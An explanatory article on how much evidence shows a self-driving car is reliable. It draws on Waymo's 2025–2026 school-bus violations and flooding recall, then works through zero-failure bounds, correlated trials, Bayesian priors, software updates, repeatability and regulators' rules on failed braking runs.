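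On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo Jaguar was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin when a westbound school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed these events from video in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.

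The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three others passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it did the same.

All of Waymo's cars had the November update by then, and the courtesy rule probably had nothing to do with this violation, because the car stopped and waited until a human agent gave it wrong information. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered that way. A strobing light is dark part of the time, so a still image might have misled the agent, but it isn't known what the agent was looking at.

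A trial of the software in a car park may not trigger this failure, which occurs only when the car is unsure enough to ask for help, a remote agent gives the wrong answer, and the software, which can reject advice, acts on it. To find out how often this happens, testers would have to include the remote agents, preferably during an ordinary shift and without telling them which questions came from a test. The same applies to trials in work zones.

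Two days later another Waymo passed an Austin school bus, this one on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* covers a further violation on 25 March.

### What the federal count can show

NHTSA had been looking into the school-bus violations since October 2025. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the November 2025 update was adequate and what caused the incidents after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update.

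NHTSA's query is not a finding that the update failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, though it could end with NHTSA demanding a new or wider recall. According to the post, which draws on the query document, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

Without the total, "most" could describe either a fall or a rise in the monthly rate of incidents. The faulty release was widely in use for about two months, and nearly a year has passed since the update. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next ten. Most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 70 per cent. If there were 10 before and 90 after, the rate would have nearly doubled. Either way, cars with the updated software were still passing school buses.

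In the public counts, by contrast, most violations came before the update. Austin recorded 19 before Waymo finished it and about seven afterwards. In Atlanta, where video of a Waymo going around a stopped bus had prompted the first federal investigation, the schools had reported six by 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Education Week (2026) put Atlanta's total at nine in January. The two cities' counts add up to 25 before the update and about ten after, so NHTSA must be using a different set of incidents. Some may come from other cities or from Waymo's own records. NHTSA may also have left out many of the districts' cases, since Bot Mutiny found only eight Austin citations listed in the document.

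Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026". If that is right, and the districts were still recording and ticketing as before, it is fairly strong evidence of progress. Austin's schools were open for roughly twenty weeks between the end of March and early November. At the previous autumn's rate there would have been about 30 violations, and even at the slower winter rate, seven or eight. But the winter violations happened with the November update installed, so something else probably changed in the spring, possibly newer software or better handling of remote requests. Waymo does not say which. Its reply also covers only citations, and a car that passes a bus with no camera is unlikely to get one.

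### Why the violations continued

The November fix may have been incomplete, with the courtesy rule still able to override the stop in some arrangement of traffic that Waymo had not tried. If so, Waymo's validation would have targeted the right fault but covered too few situations. However, nobody has publicly traced a violation after 17 November to the courtesy rule.

There is more evidence that other faults were producing the same behaviour, and more trials of the courtesy rule would not have revealed them. The wrong answer from Michigan is one clear example. Waymo also connected only 12 citations to the courtesy rule, all from 25 September or later, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations by mid-November. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation by the time Waymo filed. But Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, which doesn't fit a fault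 that made stopped or stopping cars set off again. Waymo's interest in light patterns in December and the car's question in January also suggest that its software sometimes had trouble telling whether a bus's signals were on.

Better reporting could make a successful fix look like a failure, because people find more incidents once they look for them. This explanation is unconvincing for Austin, where every bus already had cameras before the school year began. It could have affected the national count, because Waymo's engineers had been studying the problem since October and NHTSA asked the company about similar incidents in a December 2025 information request. But Waymo can also search its older driving records, so a careful search should have found earlier incidents as well as later ones.

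Waymo could distinguish between these explanations by reviewing its records of each violation since 17 November. The records should show whether the car recognised the signals, whether the software estimated that the car was blocking another vehicle, and whether a remote agent was involved. NHTSA could ask for the same analysis.

In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, a measure that did not depend on the cause of the violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had paused or planned to. Waymo kept driving. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus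 Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use for such a decision, and notes that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars.

A pause would have been a serious loss for Waymo, about eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours, and no child had been hurt. But by refusing, Waymo relied on having found every important cause within a few weeks, and the January violation had a cause that Waymo's fix did not address.

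### Flooded roads

Waymo responded to a flooding problem in April 2026 by restricting where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems with production dates going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before a car encountered the conditions that revealed it.

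Waymo imposed the restrictions the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It called this an interim remedy and was still developing the final one when it filed the recall on 6 May. The filing describes only the event of 20 April, which is not enough to show whether the restrictions worked. A dry month would produce no flooded-road incidents with or without them. To judge the restrictions, Waymo would need to record how many roads flooded while its cars were in service and how many of those roads the restrictions had already closed to the cars.

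## How many successful trials would show that a car is reliable?

About 300 successful trials in a row would support the claim that a self-driving car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of its encounters with work zones. This is true only if the trials are independent and, taken together, resemble the work zones the car will face on the road. Real tests seldom come close to meeting these conditions, so a hundred real trials can provide as little evidence as a dozen ideal ones.

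### The bound for trials without a failure

Let p be the car's failure probability. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A car that fails 10 per cent of the time still gets through ten trials in 35 per cent of attempts, so ten clean runs are weak evidence against it. A car that fails 26 per cent of the time gets through ten trials in only 5 per cent of attempts. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce so good a result less than 5 per cent of the time, and describe the limit as having 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

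p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 trials, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. They use it to estimate how common bad reactions could still be when no patient in a small trial has had one. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* covers this problem in more detail.

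| Trials, all successful | Failure probability is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Showing that the failure probability is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a car with a failure probability of 1 per cent or more would pass the 299-trial test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a car that passes has a failure probability below 1 per cent.

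To allow one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, testers need 473 trials. To allow two, they need 628. The extra trials can be worth running because even a reliable car may fail by chance. A car that fails once in 1,000 encounters, a tenth of the claimed limit, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. It would pass the 473-trial test 92 per cent of the time.

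The testers have to choose between these plans before they start. If they run 299 trials and continue to 473 only after seeing a failure, a car with a failure probability of 1 per cent has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. In practice, a developer that sees a failure will usually change the software, and it is then harder to decide whether the earlier trials still count.

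Testers also have to decide what to record about each failure. A car can fail at a taper by driving into the closed lane or by stopping in front of an open one, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar case, a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or let a dangerous manoeuvre through. It finds that logs without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

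### Which encounters the trials stand for

A failure probability depends on the mix of scenarios it covers. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the chance of failure in a scenario picked at random from those the car meets in operation, where common scenarios are more likely to be picked than rare ones. The zero-failure bound applies to that probability only if the testers pick their trials the same way.

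Suppose 70 per cent of the tapers a car meets are in daylight, and it handles all of them. The other 30 per cent are at night, and it fails at one in ten of those, so its overall failure probability is 3 per cent. If the testers work only in daylight, they can run 299 trials without a failure and wrongly conclude that this probability is below 1 per cent.

Developers often pick scenarios they expect to be hard. This can be an efficient way to find faults, but the share of these trials that fail doesn't estimate how often the car will fail on the road. Correcting many faults doesn't show that the car has become much more reliable, either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could correct hundreds of those faults and hardly change the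 failure rate. Selected trials can still yield an estimate if the testers know how often each kind of scenario occurs and weight the results accordingly. For work zones, someone has to count how often each layout occurs on the roads where the car drives.

### Ten runs at the same cones

Suppose testers set up ten cone layouts and send the car through each one ten times. They now have 100 trials, but a car that recognised a layout on the first run will probably recognise it on the next nine. Those nine runs are useful for measuring repeatability but add little evidence about other layouts.

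Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many households in one village, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. They correct for it with a number called the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives as

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, in this case the runs at each layout. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if two runs at the same layout are no more alike than two runs at different layouts, and 1 if every run at a layout ends the same way. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent trials. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 100 trials are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. If all 100 succeed, the testers can say that the failure probability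 is below about 22 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the trials had been independent.

Software can easily produce a correlation of 0.8. A car that fails 80 per cent of the time at one layout in ten, and never at the others, has an overall failure probability of 8 per cent and a ρ of 0.78. If testers pick ten layouts at random and run each ten times, this car has a 35 per cent chance of a perfect score, because that is the chance that they pick none of the layouts where it fails. If they run 100 different layouts once each, the chance of a perfect score falls to about one in 4,000.

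When clusters are large, even a small correlation matters. In the Ebola ring vaccination trial in Guinea, researchers vaccinated people in rings around each case. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* reports that the rings had about 80 people and ρ was about 0.05. It puts the design effect at about 4 (the formula gives nearly 5), so a similar trial would need 600 infections to provide as much information as 150 independent ones. The same problem arises when a developer runs 1,000 simulated variations of a single recorded work zone. If ρ is 0.05, those runs provide about as much information as 20 independent trials.

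Testers can't estimate ρ from a test in which every trial succeeded, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. They have to estimate it from earlier failures or assume a value. The clusters in Waymo's freeway failures suggest that ρ is high.

Doubts about independence have a more surprising consequence for very long tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models trials that each have an overall probability x of failing, but that fail with probability λ (lambda) when they follow a failure. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts, as they might when a car enters conditions it handles badly and stays in them for several miles. If λ is 1, the car either succeeds in every trial or fails in every one.

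A car of that extreme kind with x = 1 per cent has a 99 per cent chance of a perfect record, whether the test has ten trials or ten million. An excellent car that fails on average once in 100,000 independent trials has only a 37 per cent chance of a perfect record over 100,000 trials. The longer a perfect record grows, the more reason an assessor has to suspect that the trials were effectively all the same trial. The testers may have kept choosing easy tapers, or their checks may have missed some failures. Salako and Zhao show that an assessor with even slight doubts like these will eventually lose confidence as successes accumulate, unless the software might be free of faults, which they don't expect of driving software. A few isolated failures can help, since they show that the trials were not all copies of one another, although each failure also means that much more testing is needed.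 In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, they conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

Work-zone tests are much too short for the reversal to matter. But a developer who can do 100 runs should use most of them to test new layouts.

### A fault too rare for the test

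Suppose a car enters the closed lane at one taper in 10,000, and its developer tests it at 500 independent tapers. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 per cent, so the test will probably end without one. The developer can then correctly say that the failure probability is below 0.6 per cent. If the company's cars meet 1,000 tapers a day in service, one of them will drive into a closed lane about every ten days.

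The developer's statistics were sound, but its test was too small. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, it would have needed about 30,000 tapers, as many as the fleet meets in a month. When failures are this rare, the largest test of the car is its ordinary service, with passengers on board and crews working behind the cones. The main alternative is simulation, particularly methods such as importance sampling that run dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road.

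The same arithmetic limits how quickly a developer can tell whether a fix has worked. If the car failed once every ten days on average before the fix, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of going a month without a failure even if the fix did nothing. To support a claim that the fix cut the failure rate to a tenth of what it was, the developer needs about ten months without a failure, or longer if failures come in clusters.

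### The 275-million-mile argument

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It treats each mile as a trial and calculates how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 95 per cent confidence, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 mph.

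Those miles would only show that the death rate was below a certain level. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would need other methods.

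Ten years later, the mileage no longer looks impossible. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a rate of two million miles a week, so the total would have passed 275 million in July. But Waymo drove these miles after releasing the cars to the public, so Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody would drive that far beforehand.

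Reaching the total doesn't prove the claim either. The formula applies only if nobody dies and the system stays the same throughout, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, thinks Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right if miles without an accident are the only evidence (quoted from a mailing list by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Their argument doesn't cover cases where there is other evidence.

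### Counting what the assessor already knows

Before the first trial, a developer already has some evidence about the car. Engineers have reviewed the design and run simulations, and they may have added a simple backup system that can stop the car. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with the trial results. The assessor first states a prior, meaning how probable each value of p seemed before the trials, and then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results. The assessor can then state, for example, that there is a 95 per cent probability that p is below 1 per cent. An assessor who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely needs only one trial fewer than the table above shows.

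Choosing the prior is the difficult part. Trials with few or no failures do little to correct it, so the answer depends heavily on what the assessor assumed. A full prior also requires the assessor to judge how plausible every possible value of p is, and nobody has good grounds for that many judgments.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. The assessor states only one belief, for example "I am 90 per cent confident that the developers met their goal of one failure in 10,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim and uses that. If there have been no failures, the least favourable prior puts all the belief on two values: the goal itself, and a value only just too bad for the claim to be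 true. With θ (theta) for the confidence in the goal, ε (epsilon) for the goal and b for the claimed limit, the assessor's confidence after n successes is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the 275 million miles, using the goal that the cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

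The same formula works for trials at tapers. In this hypothetical example, the goal is one failure in 10,000, and the claim, made with 95 per cent confidence, is that the car fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Successful trials needed | Chance that a car with a 1% failure probability passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76 | 47% |
| 50% | 296 | 5% |
| 10% | 517 | 0.6% |

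The right-hand column shows how a prior can mislead. If the 90 per cent prior was justified, 76 trials are enough, and the developer has avoided more than 200 further trials. But suppose the prior came from simulations in which no cone was ever missing, and the real car can't handle missing cones. Then the assessor has relaxed the test for a car that needed a strict one, and that car passes nearly half the time.

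Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the proportion of similar systems, backed by similar evidence, that turned out to be as good as their developers believed. That seems the right standard. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after three separate fixes in 2026, so an assessor would find it hard to defend 90 per cent confidence in the next fix on the company's word.

The method has other limits. It can never support a claim stronger than the goal, however many trials succeed, because the assessor stated no belief about anything better than the goal. It also sets a strict standard after a failure. In one of the paper's examples, after a single death, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim, while an assessor who treats all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion to support the same claim. Finally, a prior is conservative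 only for a particular question. The least favourable prior for the claim that p is below 1 per cent is not the least favourable one for predicting the average failure rate, so an assessor who reuses it for that prediction will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### Do the trials still count after an update?

The calculations so far apply to a single car that doesn't change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that trials support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing of its own.

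This would be wasteful for an update that only changed the passenger's screen. But Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update to the prediction software, which is a good argument for the strict view.

Zhao and colleagues propose a method in between. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again uses the least favourable prior. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. For the hypothetical car that passed 76 trials, the same formula gives 20 new trials at 99 per cent and 192 at 80 per cent.

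The new version needs 170 million miles, far more than the 69 million that the first version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its goal, but can judge the new one only by comparison with the old. That leaves a one-in-five chance that the update made things worse, and no amount of driving with the old software can reduce it. In the model, a very long record for the old version eventually increases the number of miles the new one needs, because a better old version leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

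A developer that wants to keep counting trials from before a software update has to show that the update didn't make the car less reliable. It can rerun the old trials, though these only test layouts the software has already passed. It can also show that the update doesn't affect the software that deals with cones, but this is much harder with end-to-end machine learning.

Some researchers have instead tried to track the trend across software versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the moments when a human driver took over from the software. In the 2020 paper, the same group argues that such trends are useful for planning but shouldn't be used to decide whether a car is safe. The average can improve steadily even if one release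 made the cars worse at responding to school buses.

A company can also limit how much depends on its claim of reliability. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a small deployment and claims only that its cars will get through the next short period without a failure. It expands the deployment as the evidence grows. After a major update, the company could return to a smaller deployment, losing some income but exposing far fewer people to any faults the update introduced.

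### A good average and a bad corner

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. It bases the human figures on police records, corrects them for unreported injury crashes, and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier, peer-reviewed comparison at 56.7 million miles.

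The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has also independently analysed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates.

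| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS, TechSpot |

According to Infobae, some critics object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Newer equipment probably does explain part of the gap. But Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

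Waymo's crash comparison doesn't contradict the poor record at closed freeway lanes. It covers only surface streets, because the company says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. It also counts only crashes, and none of the known cases of cars entering closed lanes led to one.

Including those entries in the comparison would hardly have changed the average, even if every one had involved an injury. Waymo's figures imply roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Adding all 24 closed-lane entries from 2026 would raise Waymo's total to about 204 and lower the reduction from 82 per cent to 80. A company could therefore have a disastrous record in one rare situation and still publish almost the same headline figure.

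The average hides differences between common situations too. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo's overall record is the right evidence for a city assessing whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but it is of little use to a road crew that wants to know whether the next car will stay out of a closed lane. We also can't tell whether human drivers would do better there, because police crash records don't include people who drive into a closed lane and leave without hitting anything.

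## Why can the same trial give different results, and how is repeatability measured?

No two runs of a trial start from exactly the same conditions, even if nobody has touched the cones or the software. A small difference can change what the car does when the software is close to a different decision. To measure repeatability, testers repeat the trial and record how often the car passes and how much measurements such as its distance from the taper when it starts to merge vary between runs.

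### What changes between two runs

Some of the differences between runs are physical. A car that begins its approach at 61 mph instead of 60 is seven feet farther along after five seconds, so its cameras record each cone from a slightly different position. If ten runs take an hour, the sun has moved 15 degrees across the sky by the last one, and glare may now hide a cone that stood out against dark asphalt. Camera pixels and lidar returns also vary at random, even when nothing in the scene moves. This sensor noise matters most for distant cones. Suppose the software accepts an object as a cone once its confidence reaches 0.50, and the farthest cone scores between 0.48 and 0.53 depending on the noise. The software then reports thirteen cones to the planner on some runs and twelve on others.

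Differences in timing inside the computer are harder to see. Perception, prediction and planning run as separate processes, and each sends its results when it finishes. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of this timing in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planner is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same path from the same input. But it uses the newest messages available when it starts, so if a message arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner works with older information about the other vehicles.

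In one simulated scenario, Apollo had to pass a stationary vehicle near a traffic light where another car was waiting. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it planned to pull up alongside, turned left from a straight-only lane, and hit the car. Of 6,158 scenarios, 187 (3 per cent) had collisions in some runs but not in others.

Huai and colleagues solve this by recording the messages, working out which ones the planner used, and feeding those to the planner on its own. They detected the same 658 collision failures this way, with the same result every time. Engineers can then study a bad decision as many times as they like, but they still don't know how often the car will receive the messages that led to it.

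Some learned planners deliberately draw several candidate paths at random and choose among them, so a different draw can produce a different manoeuvre. Engineers can repeat a draw by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. But the draws will vary when the car carries passengers, so a test with one seed covers only one of the car's possible responses.

The same trial can give different results because other road users may leave a gap in the next lane during one run and close it during the next. If someone adds the lane closure to the car's map or the developer installs new software between runs, the second run is a different trial. Remote assistance can also change the result. In January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and another agent might have given the right one.

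### What a test track can hold still

On a track, testers can remove much of this variation. Driving robots, which work the steering wheel and pedals of an ordinary car, make the surrounding vehicles follow the same path at the same speed every time. Satellite positioning with corrections from a ground station locates each vehicle to within a few centimetres. Standard soft targets look like cars or pedestrians to the sensors and survive a collision. A surveyor can mark each cone's position so that a crew can return a displaced cone to almost exactly the same spot.

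Testers can't use a robot to drive the self-driving car, because the software under test has to drive it. They can choose the car's position and speed when the system takes over, but after that both are part of the result. They can log the sun, the sensor noise and the timing of the software's processes, but can't control them. They could cut the link to remote assistance, but then they would not be testing the service that passengers use.

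Strictly controlling test conditions makes results easier to repeat but less representative of real driving. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* why Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has begun to control its tests less strictly. Systems tuned to a narrow set of conditions could score highly but perform worse when those conditions changed in small, realistic ways.

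### Moving one cone by half a metre

Repeating a trial with the cones in the same places shows how much the results vary because of other factors, such as light or timing. Testers need to know this before they can tell whether moving one cone by half a metre changes the car's behaviour.

Suppose the car passes ten runs out of ten with the cones in their original positions and seven out of ten after the move. The move may not have caused the three failures. If it made no difference and three of the twenty runs were going to fail anyway, all three would fall in the second group about one time in ten. A developer who makes only one run before the move and one after can learn almost nothing from the comparison.

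In research for the new ratings, Euro NCAP's laboratories made changes of this kind to tests of automatic emergency braking, in which a car has to brake by itself for an obstacle. One series used four cars and a pedestrian who crossed from the far side of the road. The laboratories added a speed bump, a parked car or roadside cones, or changed the pedestrian's clothes, and recorded whether each change worsened none, some or all of a car's runs. Palao and colleagues report that minor roadside clutter such as cones greatly reduced braking in some cars that scored well without it. The cones didn't block the road or completely hide the pedestrian, so a human driver would probably have ignored them.

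### Splitting the variation

Testers can separate the variation between runs at the same layout from the variation between layouts by testing several layouts several times each. In this invented example, a car makes four runs at each of three layouts, and the testers record how far before the first cone the car starts to merge.

| Layout | Four runs (metres) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cones, daylight | 110, 118, 106, 114 | 112 | 26.7 |
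| All cones, dusk | 101, 95, 105, 99 | 100 | 17.3 |
| One cone missing, daylight | 84, 92, 88, 80 | 86 | 26.7 |

The variance, the usual measure of spread, is the sum of the squared differences from the mean divided by one less than the number of runs, so here by three. Averaging the last column gives a within-layout variance of 23.6. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.9 metres, which is how much the car's result typically varies across repeats of the same trial.

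The three means have a variance of 169.3. Part of this is chance, because a mean of only four runs is itself uncertain, so testers subtract the within-layout variance divided by the number of runs:

between-layout variance = 169.3 − 23.6 / 4 = 163.4.

That is a standard deviation of 12.8 metres. The layouts account for 163.4 / (163.4 + 23.6), or 87 per cent, of the total variation. This share is the ρ in the design effect, estimated here from distances instead of passes and failures. The estimate is rough because there are only three layouts, and more runs at the same three would hardly improve it.

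Measuring distances can also reveal a risk that doesn't show up in a count of passes. If the car must start merging at least 75 metres before the first cone, it passed all twelve runs. But with a cone missing, its average merging distance was only 11 metres above the limit, a little over twice the within-layout standard deviation. If the distances follow a bell curve, the car will merge too late in that layout about once in a hundred runs.

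Even when testers record only passes and failures, they need to separate variation between runs of the same layout from variation between layouts. Suppose car X passes 90 per cent of its runs at every layout, while car Y passes every run at nine out of ten layouts and fails every run at the tenth. Both pass 90 per cent overall, so testers who run each layout once can't tell them apart. Car Y is perfectly repeatable, even though it drives into the closed lane every time at one layout. Its engineers need to find out what is unusual about that layout, while car X's engineers should look for something that varies between runs, such as timing or a cone whose detection confidence is close to the threshold.

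A developer who never repeats a layout can't tell which kind of car it has built. A few repeats are therefore worth running even if most runs use new layouts, particularly on layouts where the car failed or nearly failed.

### Ten good runs in a row

If p now stands for the chance of passing one run, instead of failing it, the chance of passing k independent runs in a row is p^k, which is 60 per cent for p = 0.95 and k = 10. A car that handles a taper 95 per cent of the time and drives through it twice a day therefore has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in a five-day working week.

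| Chance of passing one run | Three in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |

The last row matches Apollo's 16 passes in 20 runs. A tester who ran that scenario once would probably have seen nothing wrong, and even one who ran it three times would have missed the collision about half the time.

The formula needs the value of p at one layout, and an average over several layouts can mislead. For example, two cars could both pass 90 per cent of trials on average. Car X passes 90 per cent of the time at every layout, so it has a 35 per cent chance of ten passes in a row at any of them. Car Y always passes at 90 per cent of layouts and always fails at the rest, so it has a 90 per cent chance of ten passes in a row at a layout chosen at random.

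### How many failed runs do official braking tests allow?

Regulators' rules for automatic emergency braking differ on what to do when a car passes a test on one run and fails on the next. These rules cover driver assistance, where a human drives and the system steps in only at the last moment, so none of them tests whether a car can navigate a work zone. But anyone testing a self-driving car in a work zone also has to decide how many runs to make and whether a failed run can be excused.

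Under the older procedures of the US government's rating programme, whose ratings only inform buyers, a braking system passed if it met the criterion in five of seven trials. NHTSA revised the programme in December 2024, taking account of a new mandatory standard, FMVSS 127. That standard, set out in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles.

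FMVSS 127 is much stricter about failed runs. VBOX Automotive's *FMVSS 127 whitepaper* (2026) describes the requirement as a 100 per cent pass rate on single runs, and contrasts this with the physical variation engineers find in outdoor track tests. VBOX sells test equipment, so it benefits if carmakers worry about this, but the arithmetic supports the concern. A lawsuit against the standard was pending in early 2026, and the compliance deadline had not changed.

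UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires testers to run each scenario twice. If one run fails, they may do a third, and the car must pass two of the three. Failed runs may not exceed 10 per cent of the car-to-car runs or 10 per cent of the pedestrian runs. The manufacturer and the testing body must look for the root cause of every failed run. If they can't trace the failure to a mistake in the set-up, the testing body may test at other speeds.

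According to minutes on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' international association supported treating failed runs statistically, but the UN working group left the paragraph on this out of one amendment and postponed the question. A later amendment on the number of runs and how to analyse failures took effect in January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

The next table compares the three rules for a car that brakes in time on 95 per cent of runs and one that does so on 70 per cent. It assumes independent runs and leaves out the UN's 10 per cent limit.

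| Rule for one test condition | 95% car passes | 70% car passes | 95% car passes 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no failure (FMVSS 127) | 95% | 70% | 36% |
| Two passes, one failure allowed (UN R152) | 99% | 78% | 86% |
| Five passes in seven (older US ratings) | 99.6% | 65% | 93% |

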